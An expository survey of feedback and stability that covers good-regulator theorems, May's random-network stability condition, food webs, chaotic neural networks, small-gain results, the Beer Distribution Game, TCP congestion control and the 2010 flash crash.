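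The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that intelligent behaviour does not require an internal model, because the world is its own best model. Richens and colleagues concluded instead that no agent can become generally capable without learning a model. Their theorem supports this conclusion for finite environments with fixed transition probabilities, in which the agent observes everything and can get from any state to any other. A follow-up, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), addresses environments the agent can observe only in part. The 2025 theorem also doesn't establish whether an agent uses the model to plan, only that someone else could reconstruct a model from the agent's choices.

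| Result | What the regulator must achieve | Main assumptions | What counts as a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conant and Ashby | Lowest possible entropy of outcomes, without needless complexity | Exact knowledge of the system's state | A fixed response to each state |
| *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* | Best decisions in many possible later tasks | Two stages of information, smallest possible memory | Stored probabilities of the system's states |
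| Francis and Wonham | An error that dies out completely, even after small changes in the system | Linear system, known family of disturbances | A part that can generate those disturbances |
| Virgo and colleagues | Staying in a good set of states for ever | Deterministic system, discrete steps | Beliefs that an observer can attribute to the agent |
| Richens and colleagues | Near-best success at many goals with several steps | Finite, fully observed environment with fixed probabilities | Transition probabilities that someone can recover from its choices |

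The simple thermostat has a model by Conant and Ashby's definition, because its response depends only on the temperature. It also has one by Virgo and colleagues' definition, but not by Francis and Wonham's, because it keeps no record that it could use to cancel the effect of a steady draught. Nobody could work out how the room behaves from what the thermostat does, because the thermostat has only one goal and never has to choose between alternatives. In the theorems of Wentworth and of Richens and colleagues, a regulator needs detailed knowledge of its environment because it has to be ready for many different tasks.

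## When large networks become unstable, 1968 to the present

A food web or a network of nerve cells has no separate regulator like the thermostat that controls the temperature of a bath. Each species or cell acts on several others, and the stability of the whole depends on how these effects combine. The small random samples in Ashby's 1952 book suggested that large systems of this sort are rarely stable. By 1968 a computer could do the sampling, and Gardner used one to find out how densely the parts of a system can be linked before it becomes unstable.

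### Gardner's samples

Gardner gave every part some self-damping, so that each was stable when left alone. The damping was equally likely to be any multiple of 0.1 from 0.1 to 1.0. The effect of one part on another could be any multiple of 0.1 from −1.0 to +1.0, and Gardner gave zero extra weight when he wanted many absent links. He could apply the Hurwitz test to only some of the possible systems, because an IBM 7094 took about 75 seconds to test one system of ten parts, and there are more than 10¹⁰⁰ such systems.

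| Parts | Possible links | Stable with no link absent | Absent links needed for a 75% chance of stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 75% | 12% |
| 3 | 6 | 55% | 37% |
| 4 | 12 | 33% | 58% |
| 5 | 20 | 25% | 65% |
| 6 | 30 | 6% | 74% |
| 8 | 56 | not sampled | 80% |
| 10 | 90 | not sampled | 83% |

The last column is approximate, because Gardner sketched his curves through scattered results. He tested only 100 systems of eight parts in all. Of the two-part systems sampled, 75 per cent were stable even with every link present. For ten parts, the change comes slightly higher in the detailed results than in the table. None of the sampled systems was stable with 13 of the 90 links present, half were stable with 12, and all were stable with 11.

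The change from instability to stability also became more abrupt as systems grew. In systems of four parts, the share that was stable rose gradually as links were removed, from 33 per cent with all links present to 65 per cent with half removed and 97 per cent with three-quarters removed. In systems of ten parts, removing one or two links was enough to change almost certain instability into almost certain stability.

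Gardner argued that extra links destabilise a network by creating loops, without which self-damped parts cannot become unstable. With eleven or twelve links among ten parts, each part has about one incoming link on average. Below that average, most chains of effects end before returning to where they began, but long loops soon become common as the average rises above one.

Gardner and Ashby reported results for systems of four, seven and ten variables in a short 1970 paper in *Nature*. They suggested that a large random system is stable until its connectance, the share of possible links that are present, reaches a critical level, and then suddenly becomes unstable. *On the synthesis of general systems* (Weintraub and Makridakis, 1971) extended Ashby's work and concluded that the probability of stability falls exponentially as variables are added.

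### May's condition

A forest has far more than ten interacting species. In 1972 Robert May, a physicist who had turned to ecology, analysed the stability of systems with a very large number of parts. Many ecologists then believed that food webs with more species and links were more stable, because a predator that lost one prey could eat another.

May gave every part a self-damping of 1. Any one part acts directly on any other with probability C, the connectance, and the strength of each link is random, with an average of zero and a typical size of s (the root mean square). If there are n parts and n is large, the system is almost certainly stable when

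s·√(nC) < 1

and almost certainly unstable when the left-hand side is greater than 1.

The square root comes from the random signs. Suppose 100 links of strength 0.1 act on one part. Their total would be 10 if they all pushed the same way, but with random signs they mostly cancel. In the same way, the numbers of heads and tails in 100 coin tosses typically differ by about 10, the square root of 100. The total is therefore typically about 0.1 × 10 = 1, which is as strong as the self-damping that has to resist it.

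For a large random system, the characteristic roots fill a disc in the complex plane, and the system is stable if the whole disc lies to the left of zero. Self-damping sets the centre of the disc, here at −1, and s√(nC) sets its radius (Jacquet, 2016). A designer can therefore stabilise an unstable system by adding damping, which moves the disc to the left, or by using fewer or weaker links, which shrinks it.

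With 100 parts at a connectance of 0.1, each part receives about ten links, and the condition requires s to be below 1/√10, or about 0.316. With 1,000 parts at the same connectance, each receives about 100 links, and s must be below 0.1. If connectance instead falls to 0.01, each of the 1,000 parts still receives about ten links, and the limit stays at 0.316. In May's model, adding parts lowers the limit on s only if it gives each part more links.

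May's formula is roughly right even for Gardner's small systems. Their average damping was 0.55 and their typical link strength about 0.58, so the formula predicts that a ten-part system becomes unstable above 8 of its 90 possible links. Gardner's samples shifted from stable to unstable at about 12 links.

May had adapted an argument that the physicist Eugene Wigner devised for symmetric matrices, in which any two parts affect each other equally. Random links do not have this symmetry, so May's derivation was not a full proof, and mathematicians spent years completing the theory behind it. Hastings (1982) called the result the May–Wigner stability theorem in the title of a paper on connected matrices.

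### Dividing a system into blocks

May suggested that a system might be more stable if its links fall into separate blocks. He used Gardner and Ashby's results to compare two arrangements of 12 species. If the species are linked at random with a connectance of 15 per cent, the system is almost never stable. If they form three separate blocks of four, each with a connectance of 45 per cent, all three blocks are stable about 35 per cent of the time. Each block is therefore stable about 70 per cent of the time, since 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 is about 0.34.

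The comparison slightly favours the blocks because they have fewer links. Excluding each species' effect on itself, 12 species at 15 per cent connectance have about 20 links, while the three blocks have about 16 in total. For the blocks to have 20 between them, each would need a connectance of 55 per cent. Gardner's samples suggest that each block would then be stable a little over half the time, and all three about one time in six. That is still far more often than the 12 species without blocks, which are almost never stable.

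However, the advantage depends on the blocks being small. In both of May's arrangements nC is 1.8, so his formula for large systems gives them the same limit on link strength. Blocks of four do better only because the probability of stability falls gradually in small systems as links strengthen, so they still have a fair chance of being stable past that limit. If 1,200 species at 15 per cent connectance formed three blocks of 400 at 45 per cent, the odds of stability would hardly change.

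Separate blocks have another advantage, which a single probability for the whole system does not reflect. If one block becomes unstable, the other two are unaffected. If each block has a 70 per cent chance of being stable, there is a 97 per cent chance that at least one of the three is stable.

Real systems usually have some links between their blocks. Grilli, Rogers and Allesina (2016) analysed this case with random matrices in *Modularity and stability in ecological communities*. They found that dividing a network into densely linked groups stabilises it moderately, and only for particular values of the other quantities. A network can become much less stable when most links run between groups. Castro, Adl and colleagues (2021) concluded in *Local stability properties of complex, species-rich soil food webs with functional block structure* that disrupting the functional structure and the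 pattern of interaction strengths in soil food webs will destabilise them.

### Predators, competitors and partners

As Dougoud (2018) recounts, May told ecologists to look for the "devious strategies" that keep lasting natural systems stable, rather than concluding that large ecosystems are impossible. One possible strategy is for the two links between a pair of species to have opposite signs. When a fox eats rabbits, more rabbits mean more foxes, but more foxes mean fewer rabbits. In May's matrices the two signs are independent, so only half the linked pairs would have opposite signs even if every link ran both ways.

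A two-species example shows why the signs of the interactions matter. If each species damps itself with a strength of 1, and their effects on each other are b and c, the characteristic roots are −1 ± √(bc). When b and c are both 2, the roots are +1 and −3, and deviations from equilibrium grow. If c is −2 instead, so that the two effects have opposite signs, the roots are −1 ± 2i, and deviations oscillate as they die out.

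*Stability criteria for complex ecosystems* (Allesina and Tang, 2012) extended this to large systems. When every linked pair is a predator and its prey, the disc of roots becomes a tall, narrow ellipse, which stays further from zero. When the two effects in each pair have the same sign, the disc becomes a low, wide ellipse. For a connectance of 0.1, a self-damping of 1 and normally distributed links with s = 0.5, the stability condition fails at 41 species with random signs, at 303 with predators and prey, and at 15 with an equal mixture of competitors and partners.

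They also simulated 1,000 matrices for each of several arrangements. The table gives the largest number of species at which at least half the matrices were stable, with a connectance of 0.1 and self-damping four times the typical link strength.

| Relation between linked species | Largest number of species |
|---|---|
| Both gain (mutualism) | 41 |
| Half the pairs compete, half gain | 58 |
| Both lose (competition) | 62 |
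| Random signs | 168 |
| Predator and prey, niche model | 461 |
| Predator and prey, cascade model | 1,134 |
| Predator and prey, random partners | 1,201 |

Mutualistic networks are the least stable because none of the effects cancel. Every link is positive, so the total effect on a species grows in proportion to the number of links, whereas in May's case it grows only with the square root of that number.

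The niche and cascade models imitate real food webs. In the cascade model, each species can eat only those below it in a ranking, and in the niche model it eats those within a certain range. Webs built with either model became unstable at smaller sizes than webs with random partners, although ecologists had expected such structure to make webs more stable.

Allesina and Tang found that weak links can also destabilise a predator–prey system if the typical strength s stays the same. A few strong links and many weak ones can have the same s as links of nearly equal size, but a strong effect in one direction is then more likely to be paired with a weak one in the other. A stable predator–prey web can be 7.6 times as large as a stable web with random signs if the strengths are normally distributed, and 16 times as large if they are spread evenly over a range.

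In the extreme case, the two effects in every pair are exactly equal and opposite. Each species then obeys

dxᵢ/dt = −xᵢ + (sum of kᵢⱼ·xⱼ over the other species j), with kⱼᵢ = −kᵢⱼ

The interaction between parts i and j adds two terms to the rate of change of the sum of squared deviations: 2kᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ through its effect on i and −2kᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ through its effect on j. These cancel, leaving only the self-damping, so the sum falls at the same rate however many parts there are and however strongly they interact. This is coordination in Ashby's sense, a matching of effects that makes the whole system stable. Each pair can achieve it separately, without a controller that monitors the whole system.

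### Food webs built from data

It is doubtful that real food webs are stable for this reason. In *Constructing Random Matrices to Represent Real Ecosystems*, James, Plank and colleagues (2015) examined 21 webs: twelve from soils, six from the sea, and one each from a stream, a lake and an estuary. They calculated how much self-damping every species in each web would need to make the whole web stable, and compared this with the amount needed in random matrices of the same size and connectance.

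One soil web needed damping of only 0.1 to be stable. Matrices of May's type with the same typical link strength needed between 100 and 10,000 times as much. Random matrices with the same numbers of predator–prey pairs as the real web still needed about 100 times as much, and copying the actual pattern of who eats whom reduced this only slightly. The results came much closer to the real web's when James and colleagues shuffled its actual link strengths instead of generating new ones. They repeated the comparison for all 21 webs, with 200 random matrices for each method, and found a similar bias towards instability. Across the webs, May's s√(nC) accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in the damping required.

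Allesina and Tang's explanation requires that when a predator strongly harms its prey, the prey also strongly benefits the predator. James and colleagues measured the correlation between these two effects, which is −1 when they match perfectly. It averaged about −0.06 in the soil and marine webs, too weak to matter. It averaged −0.75 in the other three webs, but the effects there were calculated with a formula that made a predator's gain a fixed fraction of its prey's loss, so the formula partly produced the correlation.

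The size of the effects on each species mattered more. An abundant species has more individuals to gain or lose, so all the effects on it tend to be large, and those on a rare species tend to be small. Random matrices that kept only the average size of the positive and negative effects on each species were about as stable as most of the original webs.

Nobody can measure every interaction in a large food web, so researchers estimated the links in these webs from body sizes, diets and flows of biomass, using three different sets of assumptions. Under all three, May's random links make ecosystems look too fragile. This agreement is good evidence for the direction of the error but weaker evidence for its size.

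May's other simplification, equal self-damping for every part, has the opposite effect and makes systems look more stable than they are. When James and colleagues varied the damping randomly around the same average, all 21 webs became less stable. In a calculation for a large random system with links of strength 0.1 between all parts, the limit for stability is 100 parts if every part has a damping of 1. If half the parts have a damping of 0.5 and the other half 1.5, the average is still 1, but the limit falls to 45 because the poorly damped parts reduce stability more than the well-damped parts increase it.

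### When growth depends on numbers

In most models of populations, a species grows or shrinks in proportion to the number of its members. This is density dependence, and the standard example is the Lotka–Volterra model. If xᵢ is the abundance of species i, rᵢ its growth rate when alone and rare, and qᵢⱼ the effect of each unit of species j on the growth rate of species i,

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ·(rᵢ + qᵢ₁x₁ + qᵢ₂x₂ + …)

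Close to an equilibrium, the effect of species j on species i is qᵢⱼ multiplied by the abundance of species i. Halving a species' abundance therefore halves both its self-damping and the effects of other species on it. In large random systems, these two changes offset each other. If all the species can coexist at an equilibrium, and their abundances are roughly independent of the random links, May's limit still holds, with s now describing the q's and every qᵢᵢ equal to −1. The roots no longer fill a disc, but the edge of the region they fill reaches zero at the same point.

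The more serious difficulty is whether such an equilibrium exists. May's calculation starts from one, whereas in the Lotka–Volterra model the growth rates and interactions determine the abundances, and some of these may come out negative. Two competing species show what happens on the way there:

dx/dt = x·(1 − x − 0.5y)

dy/dt = y·(r − y − 0.5x)

With r = 1, both species have an abundance of 0.67 and the roots are −1 and −0.33. If conditions worsen for the second species and r drops to 0.6, its abundance falls to 0.13 and one root rises to about −0.10, so the pair recovers from some disturbances much more slowly. At r = 0.5, the second species' abundance and that root both reach zero. Below r = 0.5, the first species persists alone at a stable abundance of 1.

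James and colleagues pointed out that a model with equal damping for every species rules out this gradual kind of loss, and cited an argument that it is the most common way for ecological communities to lose stability. A community that becomes too complex may therefore lose a few species and then stabilise, without the whole system collapsing.

### Chaos within limits

A network can also become unstable without losing any of its parts. In 1988 the physicists Haim Sompolinsky, Andrea Crisanti and Hans-Jürgen Sommers analysed a simplified network of nerve cells whose outputs cannot grow without limit. The lecture notes *Chaos in Random Neural Networks* set out the model. Each cell i has an internal state hᵢ, which obeys

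dhᵢ/dt = −hᵢ + (sum of Jᵢⱼ·tanh(g·hⱼ) over all cells j)

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve, nearly straight around zero and flattening out at −1 and +1. The links Jᵢⱼ are random, with an average of zero and a typical size of 1/√N in a network of N cells. The number g is the gain of each cell.

When all the states are close to zero, tanh(g·h) is nearly g·h, so the network behaves like a linear system with a self-damping of 1, a connectance of 1 and links of typical size g/√N. May's s√(nC) is then equal to g. Any activity dies away when g is below 1, but when g is above 1 the resting state is unstable and a small disturbance grows.

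The growth stops as the outputs approach their limits. Sompolinsky and his colleagues showed that activity in a very large network then fluctuates forever without settling into a repeating pattern. This behaviour is called chaos. The equations still determine every later state exactly, but two networks that start almost alike soon behave quite differently. If the difference between them grows at a rate of 0.1 per unit of time, a difference of one millionth becomes a million times larger in about 140 units. The theory is exact only for an infinite network, and a small network just above the stability limit may settle into a steady state or a regular cycle.

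In the original model this rate rises smoothly from zero as g passes 1, so chaos sets in gradually. Pazó (2024), in *Discontinuous transition to chaos in a canonical random neural network*, found that chaos can also set in abruptly if the cells' response gets steeper as inputs move away from zero, before it flattens out. Such a network shows fewer signs that it is near the limit.

The states in this network cannot grow without limit, because no output exceeds 1. A cell's state cannot remain larger than the combined size of its incoming links, which averages about 25 in a network of 1,000 cells. Most states are far smaller, typically below 1, because the links have random signs. If every cell can tolerate a state of 30, the network can be chaotic indefinitely without harm, although it will never hold anything steady.

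### Stability that each part can secure

May's condition concerns what is likely when the links are random. Someone who is building a network may want a guarantee instead, ideally one that does not require anybody to know all the links. Diagonal dominance gives such a guarantee. It requires the self-damping of each part to be greater than the combined size of all the effects on that part, ignoring their signs. (The name refers to the diagonal entries of the system's matrix.)

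The proof considers whichever part is furthest from equilibrium. Suppose its deviation is 8, its damping is 1, and the other parts' effects on it have a combined size of 0.9. Its damping pulls it back at a rate of 8. No other part deviates by more than 8, so together the others can push it outwards at a rate of at most 0.9 × 8 = 7.2. The largest deviation therefore shrinks. The same reasoning applies to any part that later becomes the furthest out, so all the deviations eventually die away.

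With a self-damping of 1 and links of size 0.1 between all parts, ten parts are certain to be stable, because each receives nine links with a combined size of 0.9. With eleven parts the total reaches 1 and the guarantee lapses. May's typical limit for the same strengths is about 100. The difference comes entirely from what each result assumes about the signs:

| Signs of the links | Stable up to |
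|---|---|
| All positive | 10 parts |
| Random | about 100 parts |
| Opposite within every pair | any number of parts |

The first row shows that the guarantee cannot be improved without knowing something about the signs. Twelve parts that all push one another in the same direction have a root of +0.1, so a disturbance grows in all of them together. Assuming random signs allows ten times as many parts, but it is a poor assumption if something makes the parts respond alike.

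Diagonal dominance limits the total strength of the links into each part, but not the size of the network. A network of a million parts is stable if no part has more than nine incoming links of 0.1. The condition can be checked one part at a time, and adding a part does not change the result for parts it does not act on. The guarantee also holds when the links have delays, which are often hard to measure. But recovery can be slow. When ten parts push one another in the same direction with links of 0.1, a deviation they all share dies out at a tenth of the rate at which each would recover alone.

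Some stable systems fail this test. Suppose two parts each have a damping of 1, the second acts on the first with a strength of 4, and the first acts on the second with a strength of 0.1. The pair fails because the effect on the first part is four times its damping. It is still stable, because a deviation that goes round the loop is multiplied by at most 4 × 0.1 = 0.4 and so shrinks on every circuit.

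The small-gain theorem, which the engineer George Zames developed in the 1960s, generalises this reasoning. Here, a part's gain is the largest factor by which it can multiply the size of any signal. If two stable parts form a loop and the product of their gains is below 1, the loop is stable. In the example, a disturbance of size 1 returns at a size of at most 0.4, then 0.16, then 0.064, and the disturbance and all its returns add up to at most 1/(1 − 0.4), or about 1.7. The theorem applies to nonlinear parts and delays of any length, and an engineer can use it without equations for the parts, given a reliable upper limit on each gain.

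The theorem doesn't account for signs or timing, so it also fails to guarantee the stability of many loops that are stable. Wiener's loop of three identical parts is stable up to a gain of 8 with negative feedback, but the theorem guarantees stability only below 1, which is the true limit if the feedback is positive. An amplifier like Black's, with a loop gain of 100, is far outside the guarantee, so its designer needs Nyquist's criterion instead.

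## Three measured cases: supply chains, the Internet and a stock market, 1986 to 2010

Gardner and May studied systems whose parts are connected at random. Supply chains, computer networks and markets have suffered large instabilities even though their parts are people and programs that act sensibly on what they can observe. In all three cases, the records are good enough to trace the feedback loops responsible.

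### Ordering beer

In the Beer Distribution Game, a teaching exercise from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week, every player fills incoming orders from stock and orders more beer from the next player up the chain, except that the factory brews its own. A delivery takes three or four weeks, and longer if the supplier has run out. Players pay 50 cents a week for each case in stock and a dollar a week for each case they owe a customer. They try to keep their team's total cost low, but they may not talk to one another, and only the retailer sees what the customers order.

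*Modeling Managerial Behavior* (Sterman, 1987), a working paper whose journal version appeared in 1989, analysed games played by students and business executives. Each game began in equilibrium, with customers buying four cases a week and every player holding 12. The only disturbance came in week 5, when customers began buying eight cases a week, and they continued to do so until play stopped at about week 36. The table gives averages over eleven games.

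| Position | Highest weekly order | Largest backlog | Largest stock | Cost | Benchmark cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retailer | 15 | 25 | 20 | $383 | $46 |
| Wholesaler | 19 | 46 | 41 | $635 | $50 |
| Distributor | 27 | 45 | 49 | $630 | $54 |
| Factory | 32 | 23 | 50 | $380 | $54 |

Orders and stocks rose and fell in cycles of about 21 weeks. Customers increased their orders by 4 cases a week, but orders at the factory rose by 28 cases a week and peaked about 15 weeks after the customers' increase.

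The average team spent $2,028, about ten times the benchmark of $204. The benchmark is the lowest cost Sterman found when he simulated the game with a simple ordering rule that had no more information than the players. He could not calculate the true optimum, which may be lower. He also discarded 37 of his 48 games because of bookkeeping errors, which were slightly more common in the games with the largest swings. The real gap was therefore probably a little wider than the table shows.

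The ordering rule has the form

order = expected demand + α·(target − stock − β·goods on order)

where α is the share of any shortfall that the player tries to correct each week, and β is the share of the goods already on order that the player takes into account. A player whose result is negative orders nothing. When Sterman fitted this rule to each player's decisions, it accounted for 71 per cent of the variation in orders on average. The average β was only 0.34, and just five players took account of more than two-thirds of what they had on order.

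Suppose a player is 12 cases short, deliveries take three weeks, and α is 1. If β is 0, the player orders 12 extra cases in each of the three weeks, because the stock has not yet risen, and 36 cases arrive to fill a gap of 12. Sterman compared this to a diner who orders another meal every time the waiter passes, until the first one comes. If β is 1, the player orders 12 extra cases once and waits.

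The water bath with a delayed thermometer had the same fault. With a three-week delivery time and β at 0, a deviation is multiplied each week by a factor z that satisfies z³ − z² + α = 0, and it dies out only if α is below about 0.62. With β at 1, the player in effect controls the sum of the stock and the goods on order. Each order changes that sum immediately, so the delay no longer affects stability, and the limit on α rises to 2, as in the bath without delay.

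Two of Sterman's players illustrate the difference. The factory manager in the Grizzly team had an α of 0.65 and ignored all the goods already on order. When the distributor's orders rose from 4 cases a week to 20, the factory's rose from 4 to 50, and the factory was later left with 69 cases in stock. The factory manager in the Suds team had an α of 0.35 and counted all the goods on order. Although the distributor's orders in that team reached 50 cases a week, the factory's rose by only 85 per cent as much as the distributor's.

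Most players were more cautious than Grizzly's, with an average α of 0.26. In the simple calculation, a player this cautious would see their own swings die out. But each player's overshoot disturbs the next player up the chain, and when a supplier runs out of beer, deliveries take longer, which lowers the limit on α.

The benchmark teams did better even though they had no central manager and did not communicate. All four simulated players used the same rule, with α and β both equal to 1, and the rule required only a player's own stock, its incoming orders and what it had on order. This is good evidence that the rule can steady the chain, but Sterman did not teach it to players and measure whether their costs fell. The evidence that people would benefit comes from simulation and from individuals like the Suds factory manager.

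Players might not find the remedy by themselves. After each game, Sterman asked them to sketch what customers had ordered. Most drew a large rise, to a peak of 12 to 40 cases a week, followed by a fall. Many said they would have done better with a more accurate forecast of demand, but a player who ignores goods on order still orders too much even with a perfect forecast.

Sterman thought it implausible that real managers forget their own orders, but he suggested that the same error arises in markets such as commercial construction, where many competing firms start projects without knowing how many the others have begun. Between 1947 and 1987, US production of materials typically deviated from its trend by 10.0 per cent, compared with 6.2 per cent for consumer goods. The larger swings further up the supply chain fit his explanation, but these totals cannot show how any firm placed its orders.

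### Congestion on the Internet

In October 1986, the flow of data between Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory and the University of California at Berkeley, 400 yards apart, dropped from 32,000 bits a second to 40. A page of 2,000 characters that would have arrived in half a second now took nearly seven minutes. In *Congestion Avoidance and Control*, Jacobson (1988) described how he and Michael Karels investigated this and a series of similar collapses.

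Computers on the Internet divide data into packets and send them through shared machines called gateways. A gateway queues packets that arrive faster than it can forward them, and discards new arrivals when the queue is full. The receiving computer acknowledges the packets it gets. If an acknowledgement does not arrive in time, the sender treats the packet as lost and sends it again.

Resending is sensible for one sender, but it creates a positive feedback loop when the network is merely slow. The first copy of the packet is still waiting in a queue, and the second makes the queue longer. This delays other senders' packets, so they send second copies too. The standard software waited about twice the average round-trip time before resending, and Jacobson calculated that this was long enough only for loads up to 30 per cent of capacity. At 75 per cent, the load on one major network during another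 collapse, round-trip times can vary by a factor of sixteen.

Jacobson represented the load on the network, measured by the length of its queues, with the equation

L(t) = N + γ·L(t−1)

where N reflects new traffic, and γ is the load left over from the previous interval, including the resent packets it causes, as a fraction of that interval's load. If N is 10 and γ is 0.5, the load goes 10, 15, 17.5 and so on, and settles at 20. If γ is 1.2, the load goes 10, 22, 36, 54 and keeps growing until the gateways run out of room.

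Jacobson and Karels (1988) reported that gateways commonly dropped 10 per cent of incoming packets. They attributed much of the trouble to "obvious" ways of programming the senders rather than to the protocols (the agreed rules for exchanging data). Their first correction was a timer that measured both the average round-trip time and its variation, and waited longer after each repeated loss. With a reliable timer, a missing acknowledgement nearly always means that a queue somewhere is full, because few packets are damaged on the way. Senders could therefore use losses as a signal to slow down, without any change to the gateways.

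Under the new rules, each sender limits its window, the number of packets it may have in transit at once. After a loss, the sender cuts its window to one packet, then doubles it every round trip until the window reaches half its pre-loss size. After that, the sender adds one packet per round trip until the next loss. Jacobson argued against continuing to increase the window by a percentage, because a network fills much more easily than it empties.

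When senders raise their rates by a fixed amount and cut them by a fixed proportion, their shares also tend to become equal. Chiu and Jain (1989) showed this in *Analysis of the Increase and Decrease Algorithms for Congestion Avoidance*, using a model in which the network signals to all senders only whether the total load is above its target. In the following example, the target is 12. Senders A and B each add 1 to their rates when the total is at or below the target, and halve their rates when it is above.

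| Step | Sender A | Sender B | Total | Next change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 8 | 10 | add 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 9 | 12 | add 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 10 | 14 | halve |
| 3 | 2 | 5 | 7 | add 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 6 | 9 | add 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 7 | 11 | add 1 |
| 6 | 5 | 8 | 13 | halve |
| 7 | 2.5 | 4 | 6.5 | add 1 |
| 8 | 3.5 | 5 | 8.5 | add 1 |
| 9 | 4.5 | 6 | 10.5 | add 1 |
| 10 | 5.5 | 7 | 12.5 | halve |
| 11 | 2.75 | 3.5 | 6.25 | add 1 |

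Adding 1 to both rates leaves the difference between them unchanged, and halving both rates halves it. So the difference shrinks from 6 to 3, then to 1.5 and 0.75. If the senders subtracted a fixed amount instead of halving, the difference would stay at 6. If they used percentages for both increases and decreases, B would always send four times as much as A.

The total never settles, but it stays within limits, as the temperature does with many thermostats. Smaller adjustments would reduce the swings but slow the approach to equal shares. Neither sender needs to know the target, the other's rate or the number of senders.

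Jacobson tested the new software on a real link that could carry 25 kilobytes a second. Four pairs of computers used the link at the same time, with windows large enough to overfill the queue. Without the new rule for adjusting the window, 4,000 of the 11,000 packets sent were repeats, and about a quarter of the link's capacity was wasted. With the rule, only 89 of 8,281 packets were repeats, and the senders used the link's full capacity. Jacobson had chosen the conditions to provoke congestion, but he compared the old and new software on the same path, so the test is strong evidence that the rule caused the improvement.

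The four connections still got unequal shares. Two got 8 kilobytes a second and the other two got 4.5, because their receivers ran older software that delayed acknowledgements. Chiu and Jain's proof of equal shares assumes that all senders get the same signal and respond together. They left open the effects of delayed signals and different response times. In *Extended Analysis of Binary Adjustment Algorithms*, Gorinsky and Vin (2002) called the assumption of identical signals unrealistic.

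The rule also depends on the senders' cooperation. If B in the example kept sending 8 whatever happened, A would have to fit into the remaining 4. Jacobson concluded that senders can keep the total within capacity, but only the gateways, where the traffic meets, have enough information to ensure fair shares. He proposed that gateways drop more of the packets from any computer that used too much of the capacity.

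The rules spread well beyond the laboratory. ESnet's *Unjamming the Information Superhighway and saving the Internet* reports that TCP, the protocol Jacobson and Karels repaired, is still the dominant protocol for moving data on an Internet with more than 3.5 billion users. It credits Jacobson with making much of the Internet's growth possible. But ESnet belongs to the laboratory where he did the work, and many other improvements contributed to that growth, so the controlled test is better evidence for the rule.

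### The crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of US shares fell by nearly 1,000 points, then recovered most of the loss before trading closed. It ended the day down 348 points, according to MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010). Staff of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulate US futures and share markets, wrote the official account, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). The commissions themselves expressed no view on its conclusions.

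The trouble centred on the E-Mini, a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500 share index. Traders were already nervous when a fund manager set out to sell 75,000 contracts to protect against a fall in the shares it held. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* explains that the fund manager's program sold at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price.

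Linking sales to volume is sensible if high volume means that many buyers are present, but volume also rises when intermediaries trade the same contracts among themselves. Suppose that each contract the program sells leads to another m contracts being traded over the next minute. The program then sells 0.09·m more contracts in response. If m is 5, this factor is 0.45 and the extra selling dies out. If m is above about 11, the factor exceeds 1 and the selling accelerates.

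The published totals are not enough to work out m, but the intermediaries certainly traded a great deal among themselves. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, exchanged more than 27,000 contracts in a short period while adding only about 200 to their combined holdings. The official report called this "hot potato" trading, according to *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, an article in the futures-industry publication FOW.

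The intermediaries' trades did not narrow the gap between investors who wanted to sell and investors who wanted to buy. Between 2:32 and 2:45 pm, the fund manager sold about 35,000 contracts. FOW also reports that all sellers who were changing their long-term holdings, including the fund manager, sold a net 80,000, while similar buyers bought about 50,000. The remaining 30,000 had to go to traders who did not want to keep them. Buyers meanwhile withdrew their offers, and a sale of a given size lowers the price more when there are fewer offers to buy. Mother Jones (2010) quotes the official finding that the E-Mini's price fell by more than 5 per cent in four and a half minutes.

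Not everyone accepted that one large sale had set this off. Waddell & Reed, the investment firm that news reports identified as the seller, replied that its 75,000 contracts were about 1 per cent of the day's trading and that the market normally absorbs such sales easily. FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe* reported this reply and an early suggestion from regulators that the fall in futures might have resulted from trouble elsewhere. The 1 per cent figure is correct, but it covers the whole day, and in the critical minutes the seller accounted for roughly 44 per cent of the net sales by investors of its kind.

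The role of high-frequency traders was also disputed. *The Flash Crash*, by Andrei Kirilenko and colleagues, examined records of individual trades and concluded that these traders did not cause the crash, because they traded in the same way as on the previous three days. This is good evidence that a change in their behaviour did not trigger the crash. They could still have contributed to the feedback loop, because the same trading rule can be harmless in a calm market and destabilising when a seller responds to volume and buyers are scarce. Similarly, Ashby's engine-driver made the same movement as before, but it opened the throttle because he had crossed the cab.

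In 2015, US prosecutors charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with placing large orders he meant to cancel, and alleged that he had contributed to the crash. The following year he pleaded guilty to fraud and to placing deceptive orders. His case complicates the official report's conclusion that nobody had manipulated the market, but a trigger of this kind is compatible with the loops the report describes.

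### Five seconds without trading

At 2:45:28 pm, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. According to IFM (2011), a study by an educational body for the futures industry, the safeguard is meant to prevent chains of stop-loss orders. A stop-loss order is an instruction to sell if the price drops to a certain level, so each sale can lower the price enough to trigger the next. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but the exchange executed none. This left no new volume for the selling program to follow and no new price to trigger further sales. Some sellers withdrew, buyers returned, and when trading resumed at 2:45:33 the price steadied and then rose.

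The timing strongly suggests that the pause helped. SEC (2010), in slides for a meeting with the CFTC, also dates the rebound from the pause. But this was a single event, and the safeguard acts only when prices are already falling steeply, so some rebound might have followed anyway. The recovery was also incomplete. According to FIA, the futures industry's trade association, the gap between buying and selling prices soon returned to normal, but the number of waiting orders stayed much lower than before.

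The selling program kept running under the same rule until 2:51. It did no further visible harm because enough buyers had arrived for prices to rise while it sold. If they had stayed away, the same programs would have faced the same conditions when the five-second pause ended, and the fall could have continued. The pause also covered only the E-Mini. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) quotes the official description of two separate crises, one in the E-Mini and one in individual shares. The crisis in shares was only beginning at about 2:45.

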